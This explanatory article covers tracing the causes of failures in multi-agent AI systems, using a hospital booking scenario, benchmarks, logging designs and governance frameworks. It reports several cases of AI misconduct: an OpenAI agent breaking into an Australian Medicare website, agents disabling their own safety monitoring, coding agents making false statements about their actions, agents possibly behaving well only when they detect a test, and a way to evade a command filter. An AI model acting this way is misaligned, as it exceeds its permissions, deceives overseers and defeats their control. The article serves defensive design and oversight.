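Researchers call the automated version of this work failure attribution. A model reads the record of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest error that led to the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first widely used benchmark, Who&When, with 184 failed runs. According to Du and Chen, the best early methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

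Later work trained models for the task and found better ways to organise the record. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and trained on about 2,500 failed runs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) explains that AgenTracer's developers produced training data by planting errors and replaying runs with changes.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the result, much like the hospital's team. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the final result, then follows handoffs and repeated names, numbers and phrases to earlier steps by other agents. A model reads the selected steps and picks the decisive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method identified the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When runs and the right step in 46.2%. The same model scored 65.8% and 28.3% when it read the whole record with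 a simple prompt, so organising the record mainly helped it find the step.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small statistical model on labelled failures. The model compares the wording of the steps within each run and ranks them. The table gives each method's accuracy in naming the exact step.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184, with errors the agents made themselves | Luo and colleagues | 46.2% |
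| LongRCA | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | Luo and colleagues, with two smaller models | 21.8% and 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257, with planted errors | Duan and colleagues | 88.5% |
| TraceElephant | 218, with errors the agents made themselves | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| CatchBench | 126, with errors the agents made themselves | Duan and colleagues | 37.5% |

The 88.5% figure is a poor guide to real investigations. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators made each failure by inserting one error into a successful run. Such errors may leave clues that natural ones don't. When Duan and colleagues removed the task description and masked the content words, their method still found 86.8% of the planted errors, down from 90.9% across all runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in this benchmark that reveal the planted step without comparing steps.

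RecordRoute did much worse on agent frameworks absent from its training data. It found 49.0% of the planted errors, while always guessing the last step found 49.4%. The hospital's booking system would also be unfamiliar to it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) sensibly proposes crediting a method only for what it adds to the best guess based on position.

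A shortlist of steps may be more useful than a single answer. On CatchBench, RecordRoute ranked the decisive step in its top three in 77.8% of runs. But these runs average fewer than nine steps, and just listing the first three steps includes the decisive one in 51.6% of runs.

Experts disagree about the decisive step too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the paper that introduced TraceElephant, experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In job 208, one expert might choose the coordinator's vague request and another the records agent's overly broad answer. Both choices would be reasonable, but a method that must name one step can't include both.

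Also, all the tasks in these benchmarks failed, whereas job 208 successfully made its booking, so software that looks for the cause of a wrong answer might find nothing to explain.

### Reports that other people can check

Ma and colleagues built an auditing agent that looks for broken rules instead of failed tasks. They tested it on 100 runs from their simulated workplaces. In 44 of these runs, the failure that the workplace was designed to study occurred. The auditor received the record, the policies and the permissions, but not the name of the failure or the researchers' scoring. An audit took about seven minutes on average.

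The strict report format required each finding to identify the interaction where the rule failed, the first abnormal step, the path to the harm, and the harm itself. The auditor also had to cite numbered steps and quote them word for word. Software can check whether a citation resolves, meaning that the cited step exists and contains the quotation.

| Auditor's model | Report | Known failures found | Findings whose citations all resolve |
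|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Strict format | 44 of 44 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict format | 44 of 44 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Strict format | 41 of 44 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 | Strict format | 18 of 44 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | 44 of 44 | 42 of 87 |

The strict format made the findings easier to check, because the free-text reports often quoted the record without identifying the step. It didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol find more of the known failures, and it didn't guarantee a proper investigation. Of Grok's 100 reports, 97 had a valid structure, but Grok often declared a run clean before the output of its own search commands had arrived.

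An incident report can cite a real log entry that doesn't support its finding. A report on job 208 might state that the clerk authorised the disclosure of the diagnosis and quote "Clerk 114 at 10:44:12" from the log. But the same entry shows that she never opened the attachment, and rule 3 gave her no power to authorise the disclosure. Ma and colleagues therefore assess separately whether the cited steps establish the violation, its cause and its effect. The hospital should assign this assessment to someone who didn't write the report.

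The results don't show how often the auditor would report a problem in a run that had none, because few of the runs were free of problems. With GPT-5.6 Sol and the strict format, the auditor reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the expected failure, and many of these problems seem to have been real. In one run, an agent told a customer that the company had frozen her rate, although nobody had done so. The auditor also had complete records, which an investigator may not have.

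### When logs are missing

The second record can supply much of what the harness's log lacks, including handoffs, approvals and messages to the insurer. But if nobody recorded what an agent read from shared memory, the team can only rerun the job to see whether the note produces the same result.

Losing the agents' inputs is especially damaging. *TelemetrySuffBench* cites a result from TraceElephant in which complete records, including the inputs, improved attribution by up to 76.5% over records of outputs alone. This is a good reason to keep the proxy's log long enough to investigate a complaint.

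Missing evidence should make the verdict less certain, but it should not clear anyone. Audita reports each degree of responsibility as a range that covers every possibility consistent with the surviving evidence. If every record of the coordinator's handoff had been lost and shared notes could have been the source instead, the coordinator's range might run from 0 to 1.

Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, for example because someone pasted it into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, which hides each agent's identity in the words it writes. A language model chooses each word or word fragment from a list of likely candidates, and each agent's secret key makes some candidates slightly more likely to be chosen. The pattern is too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each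 stretch of text against every agent, averages the scores over a sliding window, and looks for points where the best match changes. This shows which agent wrote each passage, in order.

In one test, the researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When records and shuffled or merged the boundaries between messages. They report that the method still attributed passages to agents accurately. An investigator still has to work out which passage contained the decisive error, which is difficult even when the record has all the names.

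The method would help only if the hospital had installed it before the incident, on models whose word choice can be adjusted, and if the agents had used their keys honestly. Even then, it couldn't recover a tool call or an approval. If the insurance agent reworded the coordinator's summary, the final message would probably carry the insurance agent's pattern, so the auditor would learn which agent wrote the sentence but not which one introduced the diagnosis.

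### A drill before deployment

The hospital can find gaps in its records before a patient does by staging an incident with invented patients and mock services:

1. An engineer plants a violation in one of several hundred bookings, for example by making the coordinator pass on a diagnosis. The engineer writes down the cause and every recipient, and seals the answer.
2. The engineer deletes some of the logs, such as an hour of handoffs.
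3. A team that didn't build the system receives only what a patient would report: "My insurer knows about my depression."
4. An observer times how long the team takes to stop further disclosures, find the message, identify all the recipients and explain the cause.
5. The observer compares the team's report with the sealed answer and checks whether the cited evidence supports it.

The engineer should plant the violation instead of waiting for the agents to misbehave, since they may recognise a test and behave well. Some drills should contain no violation by the agents, and the correct answer should be that the insurer learned of the diagnosis elsewhere. Du and Chen found that language models acting as judges always blamed someone, even for accidents, and people under pressure to explain an incident may do the same. If the engineer deleted the only evidence, "the record can't settle this" should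 also count as a correct answer.

Scoring of fault diagnosis should allow for near misses, since an investigator who gets within one step of the fault has probably found the problem. This matters most when the fault is something an agent failed to do. *VERSE* (2026) tested a diagnostic model on 1,354 failed runs with one planted fault each. The model identified the exact faulty step in 36.9% of runs and came within one step in 57.3%. When the fault was a deleted edit, it identified the exact step in 4.4% of cases but came within one step in 87.8%.

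The hospital should repeat the drill with different logs missing and compare the times. If the team finds every recipient in two hours with the handoff records but can't find them all without those records, the hospital needs a second copy of the records before the agents handle a real patient's file.

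## Using the same design for other agent actions

The hospital's design guards against disclosure, which nobody can undo. Agents also delete files, spend money and make agreements with other organisations' agents. Separate identities, an enforcement point outside the model and independent recording help with all of these actions, because these controls don't depend on the kind of harm an action might cause. Rules about data flow matter less when the danger is a deleted file or an overpriced order. The biggest difference between disclosure and these other actions is what people can do after a mistake.

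| | Disclosing data | Changing files | Spending money | Dealing with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which data may go to whom | Which files an agent may read or change | How much an agent may spend, in total and per order | What an agent may promise |
| Record | Contents and recipients | Effects of each command on files | Terms, limit in force and running total | Each side's own part |
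| Review | Before sending | Before changes become final | Before large orders | Before binding commitments |
| Recovery | None once someone has read the data | Restore the earlier version | Cancel before the payment clears | Depends on the other side |

### A coding agent that can delete files

Suppose the hospital uses an agent to maintain its booking software. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file misuse that suggest what could go wrong. Among the reports describing actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved writing to files, often overwriting them, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. An undo function would cover most of these cases, because a saved copy can reverse a bad edit or a deletion, though not a leak.

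Many harnesses allow or block a coding agent's actions based on the text of its commands. This works badly because different commands can have the same effect. If a filter blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python. A rule attached to the file itself applies whichever command the agent uses. YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system, applies rules of this kind and can save the user's answers. Such rules should cover the whole computer, because 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

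The record also has to show what each command did. A log entry for `cargo build`, which compiles a program, looks harmless even if a malicious component read the user's secret keys during the build. Agents' own accounts are not a reliable substitute. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false statements about what had happened in 11%. YoloFS runs in the operating system's kernel, so it can log the files that a command changed and any access it was denied, without relying on the agent's account.

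YoloFS holds back the agent's changes, and only the user can make them final. It also takes a snapshot after each command and lists the changes for the agent. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.

Programmers already use version control systems such as Git to store earlier versions of a project. But Git covers only selected files, often leaves out the most sensitive ones, and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. In nearly half of the reports where users recovered their files, recovery took substantial effort.

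With undo, the user reviews one set of results instead of approving dozens of commands. This reduces approval fatigue, though a user could still accept a list of 300 changed files without reading it. The software could list deletions and changes outside the project first.

YoloFS can reverse only changes to files. If the hospital's coding agent deletes appointments from a live database on another server, or publishes a faulty update that other hospitals install, restoring files on the agent's computer won't help. The agent should therefore work on a copy of the database, and a person should approve any change to the live one.

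### An agent that spends money

An agent that orders surgical gloves handles little private data, but it can buy too many, pay too much or deal with a fraudulent supplier, and the hospital may not get its money back. A spending limit caps the loss in advance, whether the cause is a bug, a prompt injection or a bad decision, but the agent can still waste money within the limit.

A purchase has to be within the limit in force when the agent commits to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates over several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The supplier now has a deal, and the company has to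 use the marketplace's dispute process.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before it closes a deal. An enforcement point would be safer, because it can look up the current limit even if the agent fails to seek confirmation. The same principle underlies Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing old permission checks.

The enforcement point also has to count money that the agent has promised but not yet paid:

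paid + promised + new order ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is $10,000 a month, and the agent has paid $3,000 and promised another $5,000. If the software counts only payments, a new $4,000 order appears to bring the total to $7,000, when the real total would be $12,000. All agents that spend from the same budget also need a shared counter, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment with customer compensation.

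For each order, the record should contain the terms, the limit then in force, the running total and the person who set the limit. Reid and colleagues also recommend that both sides' agents restate the terms in a fixed format before either commits. A person can then spot a mismatch, such as one agent ordering 100 boxes of gloves while the other is selling 100 pallets.

A person should approve orders above a set amount. That limit should apply to the combined total of related orders, so that an agent can't avoid review by splitting a purchase.

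Purchases can also be made reversible for a time. Reid and colleagues propose clearance periods, during which managers on either side can cancel a purchase before it becomes final. The length of the period matters less than whether anyone is at work during it. For example, a 24-hour period that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends before the purchasing office opens on Monday. Clearance periods delay urgent orders, so the hospital might exempt routine supplies from known suppliers and rely on the spending limit for those.

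### Agents of different organisations

The hospital's agents may soon deal with agents run by insurers and suppliers. Reid and colleagues wrote their framework mainly for such cases, with funding from the Australian government's industry department. The framework sorts systems into three tiers by how much common governance the agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as the hospital does with its four booking agents. Under federated governance, several organisations share a system with agreed rules, such as a claims platform for hospitals and insurers. In open environments, agents interact on the internet with no central authority. With each tier, more of the useful controls are ones that no single organisation can apply by itself.

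Permissions become harder to check because the insurer has to know whom the hospital's agent represents. Delegation tokens can supply this information if both sides accept the same kind. Even then, the two organisations may use the same word differently. The hospital might take "authorised" to mean that the insurer has agreed to pay, while the insurer's agent might use it when it has only accepted the request for processing. The organisations therefore have to agree on definitions. As Reid and colleagues point out, a standard message format isn't enough, because two agents can fill in the same field with different meanings.

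No single party holds the whole record. If the insurer wrongly refuses cover, the hospital's log contains the request and the reply, while the insurer's log contains what its agent read before deciding. If that agent consulted a fraud-detection company's agent, the reason for the refusal may be in a third log. The hospital could therefore be unable to explain the refusal even if every log is complete.

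To connect such logs, Reid and colleagues recommend a common way to identify agents and the organisations behind them, a shared tamper-evident log, and a signature from each organisation on the record of its own agents' actions. They note that a signature shows only that the organisation has committed to its account, not that the action took place. The hospital can check the insurer's account of the messages between them, but not of what happened inside the insurer.

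Some harms don't show up in any one organisation's log. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the competitors adopted pricing software. The programs weren't language models and had no way to communicate. An auditor who read one station's log would have found only ordinary price changes. To detect such a pattern, somebody has to monitor all the sellers, such as the operator of a marketplace.

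Review has to happen before an agent makes a binding commitment. When both sides are automated, they can complete a deal before a person notices, so the shared system needs deliberate pauses. Recovery afterwards depends on cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which work at human speed. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations agree in advance how they will respond to incidents. For the hospital and the insurer, such a plan could specify whom to call, which logs to preserve and how soon each must share them.

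For private data, prevention remains the main protection. The framework suggests letting agents work with placeholders, such as "customer ID", while separate software fills in only the values that the recipient is allowed to have. This resembles FIDES's use of variables. In open environments, the hospital can limit its agents to a list of approved services. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

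The framework is a useful guide to who can act on each risk, but it synthesizes other research and doesn't measure how well its controls work. Much of its evidence comes from simulations, and several of the controls need shared infrastructure that the hospital can't build alone.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Governments and the public may also need to know what agents are doing. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways to increase it.

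An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and may also show which one. It could be a watermark in an image or a line of text attached to a request. Designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. An identifier can link to an agent card, which might list the agent's permissions, developer, test results and past incidents. The insurer could then reject requests from agents that don't meet its security standards. But an agent could avoid identifying itself by using the insurer's website as a person would.

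Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen, so the company running the agent can step in. It suits clear rules, such as a ban on sending certain data or a usage limit. The monitor could also pause a large payment until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to store the data, which matters to customers who don't want a supplier to keep their prompts.

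Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. They can range from brief summaries to a full account of what an agent did. Chan and colleagues note that investigators may need logs long after an agent has stopped running, because some harms take a long time to appear. Investigators may also need to combine the logs of several agents if one continued another's work.

Deployers, the companies that run agents and offer them to users, would hold most of this information because they can already see all of an agent's inputs and outputs. The provider of a tool sees only the requests to that tool. Some users run agents without a deployer, on their own or rented computers. For these cases, Chan and colleagues consider asking cloud companies to watch for very large deployments, or asking service providers to accept only agents with identifiers. Regulators could request the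 details they need for an investigation.

Chan and colleagues worry about giving these companies so much information. If agents do people's shopping, correspondence and banking, a log of the agents' actions reveals almost as much as a log of the people's own actions would. A few companies provide most cloud computing, so if they monitored their customers, they would come close to monitoring much of society. Requiring identifiers could also concentrate power. If banks and shops served only agents from approved deployers, users would have to choose one of those companies, even if it kept excessive logs or didn't support their language.

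Several of the proposed remedies limit access to the data. An authority might receive only statistics, or records without names, and have to show a compelling need before it could identify a user. An independent body could approve such requests. To limit the power of large deployers, Chan and colleagues suggest free, open identifier systems modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites. Services could also require identifiers only for high-risk activities. These safeguards would help, but most depend on rules that a government or company could later relax, so it is safer not to collect the data at all.

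Organisations have adopted the three measures unevenly since 2024. Microsoft's Entra ID gives agents their own identities, but mainly to help organisations manage their own agents. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps. Real-time monitoring has advanced further within single products, such as Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code. Many agent frameworks keep logs, but the proposals for a common format are still drafts. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) concludes that visibility into agents is still limited, partly because they are too fast and too numerous for traditional monitoring. It also points out that, unlike human workers, agents can be designed to record their own activities automatically.

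### Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had failed to obtain non-public data from another agency before it retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament.

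OpenAI found the breach in a later review of billions of test and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email the next afternoon. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

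Officials could investigate their own portal, but the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed it on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The incident is relevant to the principle that an inquiry across organisations needs records from every party and an agreed way to obtain them quickly. An earlier notice and a shared record might have resolved the uncertainty sooner, but neither would necessarily have prevented the breach, which depended on what the agent could reach and how well the portal was protected.

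In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Anderson requires a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, so an agent shouldn't have permission to change the software that monitors it, even when its job is to maintain related code. A log could help people discover such a change, but preventing it requires a restriction outside the model.

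### The case against wide logging

One objection is that logging agents also means watching people, because the hospital's record includes patients as well as the requests and approvals clerks make.

Chan and colleagues reply that the amount of data collected should depend on the risk. The hospital could check some low-risk actions in real time and store nothing. That protects privacy, but investigators would have no evidence if the check missed something. The hospital needs a record of consequential actions, but it could let staff representatives see who has opened it.

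Chan and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs are also more expensive for deployers and take more skill to analyse. Most of the expense is staff time. If the hospital's staff read 1% of 10,000 daily actions and spent two minutes on each, the work would take more than three hours a day. Software can compare records and select the entries that need attention, but someone has to maintain it and follow up its alerts. A small clinic might do better to give its agents fewer permissions, so that there is less to check.

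A third objection is that a large archive creates false assurance. Managers may assume that somebody is watching because the system records everything. OpenAI had enough information about its agent's run to identify the Medicare breach, but took up to 54 days to document it. Chan and colleagues point out that even people who know exactly what agents are doing may be unable to stop them. For example, a patient who obtained the hospital's entire log still couldn't control where its agents sent her diagnosis next.

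This objection is a good reason not to treat logging alone as a safeguard, but deleting the logs would not help the patient. The hospital can assign someone to review each kind of alert within a set time and give that person the authority to stop the agents. It should also ask which entries an investigator would need, because keeping entries that nobody will review or use in an investigation puts people's privacy at risk for no benefit.
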